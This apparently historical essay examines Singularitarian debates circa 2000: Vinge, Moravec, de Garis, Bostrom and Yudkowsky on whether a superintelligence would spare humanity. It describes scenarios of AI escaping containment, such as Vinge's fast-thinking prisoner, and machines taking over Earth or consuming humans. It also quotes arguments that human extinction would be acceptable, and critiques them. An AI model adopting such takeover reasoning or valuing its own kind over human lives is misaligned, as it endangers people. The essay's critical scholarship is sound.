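# Would a superintelligence care whether humanity survives? The Singularitarian debate around 2000

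## What the Singularitarians expected and where they argued

In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) told other readers of the Extropians mailing list that some of them could contemplate "with equanimity" events that would horrify many outsiders, including human extinction. Whether such calm made sense depends on what a superintelligence would do with people and how much its makers ought to care.

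The readers he had in mind belonged to a small online community that grew up in the 1990s. They expected somebody to create greater-than-human intelligence within a few decades, and they called this event the Singularity because they thought nobody could predict what would come after it. Those who worked to bring it about called themselves Singularitarians. They hoped for an end to pain, poverty and involuntary death. Some also accepted that the Singularity might wipe out humanity, and they disagreed about how bad that would be.

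### The intelligence explosion

The expectation goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In an early version of his argument, Good (1962) supposed that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a lizard is handicapped by its small brain, so engineers who had built such a machine could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively at that stage.

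Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) stated the reasoning briefly. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he believed that human survival depended on building one early.

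Good's definition strictly yields only one round of improvement, but an explosion needs many rounds, each worthwhile and quick. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left this repetition implicit, and allows for cases in which the gains "quickly fizzle out". In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, its editor, Gordon Worley, described an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then needs half as long to design the next doubling. If the first design takes a year, the whole series takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, a sum that never exceeds two, so in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This result depends entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes no more thinking than the last.

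Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew darker conclusions. His paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He explained why change would then speed up so much by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection can test variants, whereas people run the tests in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would pull ahead of people in the same way, and Vinge foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

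He did consider ways this might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers thought, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress might level off before any machine became aware.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations drop that condition. Vinge kept it but rejected the hope behind it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued against locking it up by asking readers to imagine themselves as prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. He also argued that built-in rules strict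 enough to work would make the machine less able, so competition would favour versions without them. He thought competition would make a ban useless too, since anyone who held back would let somebody else get there first.

These arguments give reasons to think that people could not restrain a superintelligence, but they don't establish what it would want if unrestrained. Vinge himself was unsure. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes the best-known form of his prediction, that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Physical extinction was one way this might happen. Vinge thought there might be worse outcomes, such as a world that kept human-level minds as components in larger ones, but he also described a happy version in which people became their own successors.

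### The lists and the institute

Much of the argument over these prospects took place by email. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, both named after a word coined as the opposite of entropy. The extropians were an early, libertarian-leaning group of transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences, and recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. A correspondent told Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, that the list had once admitted only paying members and that nobody had archived its early days.

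In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians list to examine Vinge's idea properly. He complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any one topic critically. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the list.

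Hanson used the debate to attack the arithmetic of ever-quicker doublings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer on the list, had published a version in which computers take over designing faster computers. Hanson replied that if twice as many people went into computer research next year, nobody would expect hardware to improve twice as fast. More researchers are not quite the same as faster researchers, so this does not refute the model, but it does put the burden of proof on those who hold it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback. Vinge reduced his claim to saying that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson then gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than big changes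 after superhumans arrived. Vinge also ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very sudden takeoff first, followed by an outcome in which programmers never learn to manage the complexity and so no Singularity occurs.

Yudkowsky wanted less debate and more work, so in April 1999 he set up a separate list for people who were trying to bring the Singularity about. In its rules, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he barred philosophy, ethics and the question "Whether a future is desirable in principle", and sent anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians. This helps to explain why the quarrel over extinction broke out where it did, since it was off-topic on the list meant for the people most committed to building a superintelligence.

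Another list, SL4, began in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about future technology. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes the list as an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who could discuss such ideas coherently. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI deliberately designed to benefit people. When the institute gained charitable status in 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave its long-term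 purpose as implementing the Singularity directly. By January 2001, according to his reply in the thread that Fehlinger had joined (Yudkowsky 2001), he had moved his own date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008.

The debate involved few people, but they wrote a great deal. One folder in the archive of the *Extropians* list holds 1,633 messages. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998 for transhumanists of all political views, had about 3,000 members in 2005, and the Singularitarians were only one part of that movement. In his 1999 notice, Yudkowsky asked applicants to say something about themselves if he did not already know who they were, which suggests how small the group was.

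Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagreed about the Singularity. Some thought it likely, and others doubted that progress in AI would ever bring sudden, dramatic change. Being a Singularitarian required more than believing the Singularity would happen. A man writing as Mark Plus had coined the word for people who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to those who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who act to bring it about. Under his principles, Singularitarians could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, but only if they believed it would exterminate Singularitarians too.

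### A forecast and a value judgement

That condition shows how much the definition left open, and why people can be calm about extinction because of quite different beliefs. Some of that calm came from a forecast about whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, and some from a value judgement about whether its builders should mind if humanity did not survive.

A person's prediction about whether a superintelligence would spare humanity doesn't determine how much she values human survival. A programmer who is certain that her machine will pull people apart for their atoms may scrap it in horror, or she may finish it because she thinks the machine is worth more than the people. If she is certain that it will be kind, she may still hold that human survival matters more than anything else about the project, or she may regard the kindness as a pleasant extra.

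Yudkowsky considered the grimmest of these combinations in the *Principles*. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that people somehow knew any superintelligence would exterminate them. Even then, he wrote, all humanity might share this "Shiva-Singularity" as a goal, because to die creating something better seemed to him less pointless than to die of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He ranked this outcome far below a future of endless growth for everyone, but even the certainty of extermination did not settle for him whether to build a superintelligence.

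Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would be indifferent or kind has to assume that people can say something about how a far greater mind would behave. Many on the list doubted that they could. In September 1998, Mitchell Porter made fun of such predictions by announcing that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and discovered what would happen at the Singularity. He reported that the flip had confirmed that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to human beings and would not raise them to its own level.

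Hal Finney, one of the regulars, responded seriously to this doubt in the same debate. He started from a popular comparison, in which people are like insects next to posthumans, and insects understand nothing about people. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people doesn't show that people would fail to understand posthumans. Insects do have a working model of their surroundings, and the fair test is whether that model handles people as well as it handles everything else. It often does. Butterflies treat a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sometimes exactly right, and fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

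Finney's argument seems sound as far as it goes, and indifference is a very simple prediction. But his examples make prediction look easier than it would be with a superintelligence. Insects have successful habits because countless generations of them met people, or large animals like them, and either lived or died. Humanity would have no such history with superintelligence. A butterfly's model of people also fails when the stakes are highest, since the butterfly can't use it to predict that somebody is about to plough up the meadow. People could still make the kind of forecast that Finney himself mentioned, which starts from very general principles such as selection and evolution. If even those principles fail, nobody has grounds for expecting either kindness or indifference.

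### Killing, replacement and transformation

The value judgement is worded more loosely. "Extinction" can mean at least three things: something kills everybody; people die out, perhaps peacefully over generations, while machines carry on; or people change themselves until nothing human is left. Vinge's end of the human era can also cover all three, yet hardly anyone who minds the first minds the other two as much.

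Finney (2001), replying to Fehlinger, wrote that it did not matter much whether our descendants were "meat or metal". He was talking about replacement, and the remark implies nothing about the lives of people already born, but a reader who thought he meant killing would find it monstrous. The word "humanity" caused the same confusion. Fehlinger had reported Yudkowsky as saying that the fate of humanity was of no consequence. Dale Johnstone objected that the word must have meant "human-ness" and not the people now living, and Yudkowsky thanked him for putting it so well.

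The transhumanists' standard example of transformation is uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. In Bostrom's description, a machine scans a brain in fine detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices, software reconstructs the network of neurons, and a powerful computer runs the result. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person survives in a new body or dies and leaves a copy behind. If everyone uploaded, they would therefore also disagree about whether humanity had been killed.

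Slow change raises a similar problem. Vinge argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would repeat itself like a tape loop. It has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have for the person it once was. A long enough transformation may therefore replace a person even though no one dies.

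## Moravec and de Garis on machines as humanity's heirs

Some people who expected machines to replace humanity did not regret the prospect. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people should welcome it because the machines would be their children. Hugo de Garis, who designed what he called artificial brains, thought the machines might exterminate people and wanted to build them anyway. The extropians knew the work of both men. Max More included an essay by Moravec in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference (1994). Finney (1997) wrote *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* for the list after *Wired* had interviewed de Garis, and compared the two men's forecasts.

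### The mind children argument

Moravec argued that simple organisms inherit nearly everything through their genes, but people also inherit a huge store of information kept in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) quoted on organism.earth, he wrote that this culture still depends on living human beings, though machines do more to maintain it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He didn't think DNA had served minds very well, since a person's genes usually survive her death in her relatives, whereas much of what she learned dies with her.

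When he wrote *Robot* (1999), Moravec put the point in terms of the family. In his own synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he described the future machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He did not lay the argument out formally there, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The most valuable things people pass on are their minds and their culture, and neither needs a human body.
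2. People will build machines that take over this inheritance and carry it further than people can.
3. Anything that inherits people's minds and culture in this way is their child in the sense that matters.
4. Good parents give their children every advantage and then make way for them, and nobody thinks it a catastrophe when the children succeed them.
5. So it would be no catastrophe if intelligent machines succeeded humanity, and people ought to help them do it.

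The second step is Moravec's forecast that robots would be as clever as people by about 2040. He estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to match the human retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain, then extrapolated from the past growth of computing power. The other steps concern value, and none covers how the machines would treat the people they succeeded. Moravec wrote a good deal about that elsewhere, and he expected the machines to treat people well at first but not indefinitely.

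### Retirement and the Exes

Moravec did expect people to live very comfortably at first. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), which More later published, he imagined robots taking over all productive work while governments taxed the robot companies and paid the money out as a pension. The retirement age would gradually fall "towards birth". Only humans would vote, and they would require every company to build the law into its motives, so that it had no desire to cheat. If a company went wrong anyway, the others would suppress it, by force if necessary.

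People would lose some independence under this arrangement. Companies competing for customers would understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". *The Futurist* (1999), summarising *Robot*, reported that Moravec thought humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt, who interviewed him for *Wired* in 1995, objected that a second set of rules to catch machines that had broken the first set still looked unstable. Platt's *Superhumanism* records that Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people made the machines.

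Moravec proposed that people on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would give up the legal standing of a human being, including police protection, a subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a home in space and complete freedom there. Moravec called these emigrants "Exes". He also used the word for the space divisions of failed robot companies, which would carry on without customers, taxes or human supervisors. He described such a division to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

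In *Robot*, Moravec describes life among the Exes as dangerous. When Fehlinger remarked on the Extropians list that Moravec painted some scary pictures, another member, Samantha Atkins, asked where Moravec had written that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers from Earth. Fehlinger answered from memory that he thought the Exes would eat them, and five days later he posted the passages with page numbers. Moravec compares the Exes to the microscopic creatures in pond water, except that some might be the size of planets. An Ex that fell behind would probably be eaten by its neighbours, with its "useful thoughts reorganized to serve another's goals". Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes. A few might escape in fast starships, like newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under greedy birds, and others might negotiate good terms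 for their absorption in advance.

Moravec thought people who never left Earth would do no better in the end. "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever," he writes in *Robot*, because something in the Exes' ecology will eventually come back to harm them. He told Platt that machines developing freely in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet for their own use. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

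He also expected the machines to bring everybody back, because they would take an interest in people as their ancestors and have enough computing power to reconstruct human society atom by atom. Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes part of a draft in which an expanding region of pure computation swallows early Exes in their starships and entire alien biospheres. The region memorises whatever interests it, and the creatures inside "may continue to live and grow as if nothing had happened", unaware that they are now simulations.

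### How far the comparison with children holds

Moravec insisted to Platt that robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But parents normally die of age or illness, whether or not they have children, while in Moravec's forecast the heirs cause the deaths. Humanity also has no natural lifespan. It survives by replacing its members, and it could go on doing so alongside the machines.

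Moravec wrote in his synopsis that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This is an ugly principle when applied to actual parents. Many retired parents contribute little to the economy, and no decent child concludes that they should stop existing.

A defender of Moravec could drop the killing from his scenario and keep the rest. Suppose that people lived out their retirement in peace, had fewer and fewer children because they preferred other things, and left the solar system to the robots. Nobody would have died early. Moravec also had a good reason to want machine heirs. Climate, disease, an unstable sun or a large comet might one day destroy a species confined to one planet, and machines could survive where people could not. This is the best version of his case, and it makes replacement look far less sinister. Even so, these dangers give people a reason to have heirs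 without giving them a reason to die out before disaster strikes.

Moravec's own answer to the charge of killing was resurrection, which is much harder to rely on. It works only if an accurate copy of a person is that person, and transhumanists disagreed about this. It also depends on what the machines would want. Moravec compared their interest in humanity with people's interest in the origins of life, but biologists who study early life don't feel they owe it anything. He added, with amusement, that the machines could use data compression to leave out "the redundant stuff that isn't important". The machines would decide what was important, so a person might reasonably hesitate to agree without knowing more.

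Moravec did give a reason to expect decent behaviour from the Exes. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that people can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex would have room in its memory for billions. A cheat could never escape its reputation, so trustworthy Exes would find it much easier to join in profitable exchanges. This argument is sensible for Exes that have something to offer one another, but it doesn't protect a latecomer from Earth who has nothing to trade except the matter she is made of. Other Exes would have little reason to avoid a neighbour that had consumed her, particularly if they considered this routine, as Moravec supposed.

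The machines' resemblance to people might not protect humanity either. Moravec thought that robots would learn their goals from people and should keep many of them. Yet he also expected Exes to redesign themselves continually, with Darwinian selection as the "final arbiter" of which designs lasted. He hoped that each Ex would keep a core of principles that it rarely altered, but he expected even those to evolve. After enough generations, the Exes might value whatever had helped their ancestors survive in space, which might have little to do with what people valued.

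People alive today have not agreed to let machines replace humanity. When Platt asked about people who did not love progress, Moravec first said that they would get used to it, then argued that the market would let everyone choose. Customers would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that could learn, and later to one that said it was conscious. But someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to the end of the human race, and a neighbour who refuses to buy one faces the same end.

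Moravec might have answered, correctly, that no generation asks its elders for permission to take over, but elders do not usually have to accept a risk of extermination. He relied more on the argument that the takeover was inevitable, comparing people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. But his advice to give the machines every advantage is pointless unless people can influence what happens, and if they can, they can also ask one another what should happen.

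In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) doubted that even Moravec's gentlest future would preserve what people care about. Moravec hoped that people would move their minds into machines and live forever. Leithauser suggested that mortality shapes human lives so thoroughly that an immortal might no longer be human, in which case humanity would become extinct on the day people became immortal. He thought much of the art people now revere would suffer too, because it speaks to a shared helplessness in the face of death. An immortal reading *Hamlet*, for example, might well miss something. Most people would probably accept that loss rather than die, so Leithauser's point is a stronger reason to doubt that immortals would be human than to refuse immortality.

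### De Garis and the artilects

De Garis was much less cheerful. In 2001 he headed a group at Utah State University that designed artificial brains. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), he called machines of godlike intelligence "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He wrote that nobody could be certain artilects would respect human beings as their parents. People swat mosquitoes without a thought, he argued, even though no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. Humanity's survival might likewise be "a matter of supreme indifference" to an artilect. He presented this as a risk but did not estimate its probability.

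De Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, out of something like religious awe, and "Terrans" would want to stop them. Terrans would reason that the risk stays at zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect, and that killing a few million Cosmists is justifiable if it saves billions of people. They would also have to strike early, because once artilects existed it would be too late. Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis doubted that governments would stop the research, because neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other build smarter robot soldiers.

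De Garis called people who hoped to avoid the conflict by gradually turning themselves into artilects "Cyborgs". He thought they would make matters worse. A piece of computing matter the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the capacity of a brain, so Terrans would believe that a mother who added one to her baby's head had killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect. They would be even more afraid if they couldn't tell from a distance who was still human.

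De Garis's forecast of billions of dead came from a graph in his 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. He plotted a million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extended the line to the late twenty-first century. The arithmetic is roughly right, since deaths rose about 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, and another such rise over a similar period would give between five and six billion. But three wars are very few points for a curve, and de Garis chose them because they were enormous. The graph also jumps from the Second World War straight to the artilect war, leaving out the decades after 1945, which had no war on that scale.

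De Garis was unusually open about which side he was on. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he wrote in the draft, and he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity chose never to build artilects. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he went further and ranked the extinction of the human species as "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects". He admitted that this view both sounded monstrous and was monstrous.

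In public, de Garis nevertheless argued as a Terran, so that people would have time to stop the Cosmists if they wanted to. He was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", and he mentioned that the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He kept working, however. He expected near-human machines to take decades, and he thought robots could meanwhile relieve people of a great deal of boring and dangerous labour.

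### What one artilect is worth

De Garis supported his ranking of the two tragedies with an estimate, in the 2008 paper, of how far an artilect's processing capacity could exceed a human brain's. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some ten thousand connections, and each connection signals at up to ten bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. An artilect small enough to carry could hold about 10²⁴ bits if it stored one bit on every atom. If it switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, it would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second by his rounding. An asteroid-sized artilect would reach 10⁵² bits per second, the raw capacity of 10³⁶ (a trillion trillion trillion) human brains.

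In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that to the Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, which is the ratio of a handheld artilect's processing capacity to a human's. By the same rule, an asteroid-sized one would be worth a trillion trillion trillion. To infer worth from capacity, a Cosmist has to assume that a device that processes more bits has a correspondingly greater mind, that a mind's worth rises in proportion to its capacity, and that worth adds up across individuals, so that enough of it in one place can make up for any number of deaths elsewhere.

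De Garis himself gave evidence against the first assumption when he noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's processing rate but still far from intelligent by human standards. Hardly anybody accepts the second assumption when comparing people. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers doesn't ask which of them thinks faster, and she doesn't count one swimmer as two people because that swimmer thinks twice as fast.

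The third assumption leads to absurd results when the numbers are this large. About six billion people were alive in 2001. If an asteroid-sized artilect is worth 10³⁶ of them, a Cosmist should accept the certain death of everybody on Earth in exchange for one chance in a hundred trillion trillion of building it. Smaller artilects would not be safe either, since the asteroid-sized one is worth a trillion hand-held ones. A Cosmist who followed this assumption consistently would have to let a bigger machine dismantle the artilects he had just built, and a still bigger one dismantle that machine.

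The Terrans in de Garis's story also count lives, weighing the deaths of a few million Cosmists against the survival of billions. Each side can therefore justify mass killing by its own calculation, which is a large part of why de Garis could find no way to avoid the war.

De Garis's best reply is a comparison with mosquitoes. Nearly everyone thinks that a person matters more than a mosquito, and the reason surely has something to do with what a person can think and feel. Anyone who accepts this can't rule out in advance that some mind might rank as far above people as people rank above mosquitoes. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that lower-ranked lives may be traded for higher-ranked ones. Someone can hold that every creature able to understand its own life and want it to continue has a claim not to be killed, and that this claim is no weaker against a more intelligent being. On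 that view, an artilect could be more admirable than a human being without being entitled to kill one.

De Garis also told a story about a powerful alien that visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. As a result, plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth never exist. Most readers will agree that the alien has done something terrible, even though the rise of larger creatures was, as de Garis put it, "no picnic for the bacteria". He thought that refusing to build artilects would be a loss of the same kind, and that people are too dim to imagine an artilect's equivalent of the Ninth.

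The story does show that a future without some great thing can be worse, even if nobody is around to miss it. It shows much less about extermination. Bacteria have no plans or fears, so they lose nothing by becoming food, and they still exist in vast numbers. The alien also prevents complex life for ever, whereas people who decline to build artilects this century can still build them in the next. De Garis liked to compare an eighty-year human life with a universe billions of years old. On that scale, a few hundred years spent learning to build artilects that would leave people alone would be a very short delay.

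### The votes

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide, in a highly advanced form," to wipe humanity out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the votes split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

These votes are weak evidence. De Garis gives no count of the talks or the voters, and people who go to a lecture on godlike machines are not a fair sample of humanity. They had also just spent an evening listening to a speaker who was a Cosmist at heart. A more serious problem is that the question mixes a forecast with a value judgement. One person might vote yes because she thinks the risk is tiny, and another because he would accept human extinction if it meant building an artilect. Only the second agrees with de Garis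 about which tragedy is worse, but a show of hands counts both the same way. At most, the votes suggest that many people who had heard him speak did not think the mere possibility of extinction was enough to rule out artilects.

### Heirs with nobody inside

Both men assumed that the machines' lives would have some value. If the machines felt nothing, nobody would enjoy what they inherited or created, even an artilect's equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth.

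Leithauser noticed how quickly Moravec passed over the question of whether a robot would feel anything. In *Mind Children*, Moravec proposes calling a robot's success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain". Pain interrupts whatever the robot is doing, and pleasure makes it more likely to continue. He soon drops the quotation marks and writes as though the robot's pain and a person's were the same. He told Blair that a robot with a model of other people's feelings could apply it to its own behaviour and report that it had been loving or afraid, and he thought this came very close to human consciousness. But such a robot would make the same reports whether or not it felt anything.

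Moravec had a better argument, which he had first used at school. Imagine that a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person goes on talking and behaving as before, and it is very hard to say at which neuron she would stop being human, or stop feeling. This gives some reason to think that a machine could be conscious if it closely copied the workings of a human brain. It gives little reason to think the same of robots that engineers have built from scratch to run factories, or of Exes that have rebuilt themselves many times to keep ahead of their neighbours.

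Competition might remove conscious experience even from heirs who began with it. Bostrom described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay he had left half-written since 2001. He supposed that people upload and copy themselves, and that engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules for particular tasks. A mind can then buy a calculation from a specialised module instead of doing it itself. Standard modules work together more easily, so they earn more, and whole, human-like minds gradually lose out. The economy could grow more intelligent and complex until no one in it was conscious.

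In a second scenario the heirs stay conscious but stop doing anything that makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, dancing and friendship partly because such tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom saw no guarantee that these tastes would remain an advantage. If minds that did only dull, repetitive work proved fittest, they would multiply until they crowded out the rest.

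Moravec had considered much the same process and expected it to end well. He told Platt that competition among machines would squeeze out everything except thought, until "almost everything that happens is meaningful". Bostrom's scenarios directly challenge that confidence, because competition selects for whatever spreads, and there may be no one to whom the result means anything. Bostrom argued that, if evolution was heading this way, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it by changing which kinds of mind prospered. Moravec, by contrast, had given the future in his synopsis to the "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints.

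When Bostrom announced the essay on SL4, readers were already arguing about whether a better-designed mind would keep its subjective experience. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that the essay covered much of what he himself had been trying to say. Another member, Jeff Medina, argued that removing subjective experience from a mind would gain nothing, since blind people are no more competitive than sighted ones. He also doubted that anyone could remove it from a sufficiently intelligent being that reflects on its own thinking.

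Wilson answered that human experience comes with biases and poor self-knowledge, so a perfectly rational design would always get more done with the same computing power. If he was right, competition would favour minds without experience, as Bostrom feared, whereas on Medina's view Moravec's heirs would keep their experience however hard they competed. Neither produced evidence that would settle the question, and Medina's doubt remains the best available defence of the mind children.

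Wilson also gave a reason to doubt that heirs would inherit human values along with human knowledge. Peter McCluskey had suggested that people whose goals conflict can drop the least important ones. Wilson replied that many human goals are built into the way people think rather than written down anywhere as goals, so a person who moved to a very different kind of reasoning might lose them without deciding to.

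Sebastian Hagen did not share the fear. He couldn't see why humour, love and sport should bear on the value of human life, and he wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He also asked what right people had to call a society worthless when they could not understand it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who judges superhuman heirs by human tastes, and it resembles de Garis's point that people could not appreciate an artilect's music. But people who cannot tell whether such a society has any value also have no grounds for giving up their lives to bring it about.

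Hagen complained that protecting such pleasures would make minds less efficient at solving problems. Wilson asked what else made human life different from a theorem-proving program running on a PC. He said the inefficiency would only make things take longer, and that there was no hurry once somebody had dealt with the competition.

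## Yudkowsky's early argument that a superintelligence would find out what is right

Moravec and de Garis both thought they knew what made machine successors worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't. Between 1996 and 2000, starting as a teenager, he argued that this ignorance was itself a reason to build a superintelligence, because it could find out what matters when people could not. He spread the argument over several essays and many mailing-list posts, but it goes roughly like this:

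1. Either something has real value or nothing does.
2. If nothing does, no choice is better or worse than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do.
3. If something does, people don't know what it is and probably can't work it out for themselves.
4. A superintelligence could work it out, and would act on the answer.
5. So people should build a superintelligence, and quickly.

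Humanity's survival does not appear in any of these steps. Yudkowsky hoped people would survive, and at first predicted that they would, but he meant the conclusion to hold either way.

### The interim meaning of life

Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that his interest began with a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He read there of a point in history where "extrapolation breaks down", and said he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in November 1996, he published a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted its opening lines, in which he used the growth of computing speed to calculate a date of 2021 for the Singularity and added that he would like to reach it sooner. He told the Extropians list in his announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996),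 that the essay would make clear how incomprehensible minds smarter than humans would be. The essay also gave an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

A list member writing as Twirlip asked why the meaning of life should be the same for everyone, since to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky answered in December 1996 with a theory of goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, gets the tissue to blow her nose, and blows her nose to stop an itch. If she finds a tissue in her pocket, she no longer has a reason to cross the room. Anyone who keeps asking for reasons eventually reaches a goal that came from evolution or upbringing, and Yudkowsky thought these goals had no justification.

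Two months later, Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a few lines of code. He gave survival a value of 700, reproduction 400 and embarrassment −300. Dressing properly had no value of its own, but it helped with reproduction (a weight of 0.32) and prevented embarrassment (a weight of −0.74). The value of dressing properly was therefore 400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350. All 350 points come from the values given to reproduction and embarrassment, neither of which has a justification.

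Yudkowsky used "Meaning of Life" to mean a goal that would end this regress by justifying itself, without help from any other goal. He compared it to the First Cause, the supposed start of the chain of causes, which itself needs no cause. Because a First Cause would not depend on anything else, he expected the Meaning of Life to be the same for every observer. He hadn't found such a goal, so his interim goal was to find it through the Singularity. He thought any mind that questioned its own goals would reason the same way.

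Yudkowsky's comparison with the First Cause doesn't show that a goal needing no further justification would give everyone a reason to pursue it. A person who dislikes itching needs no further reason to scratch, but her dislike gives her neighbour no reason to scratch. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that the Meaning of Life was a private experience such as pleasure, and replied that its justification would still apply to everyone, just as an explanation of consciousness must apply to all minds. But a correct explanation of consciousness would not give all minds the same experiences. Similarly, a correct explanation of why pleasure matters might give every creature a reason to pursue its own pleasure and no reason to care about anyone else's.

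In 1996 Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical and would not kill people. He thought that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it. If human lives had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that they did have meaning, so his forecast was reassuring. His value judgement was much less reassuring, because he thought that whether anybody should mind human extinction depended on whether human lives had objective meaning.

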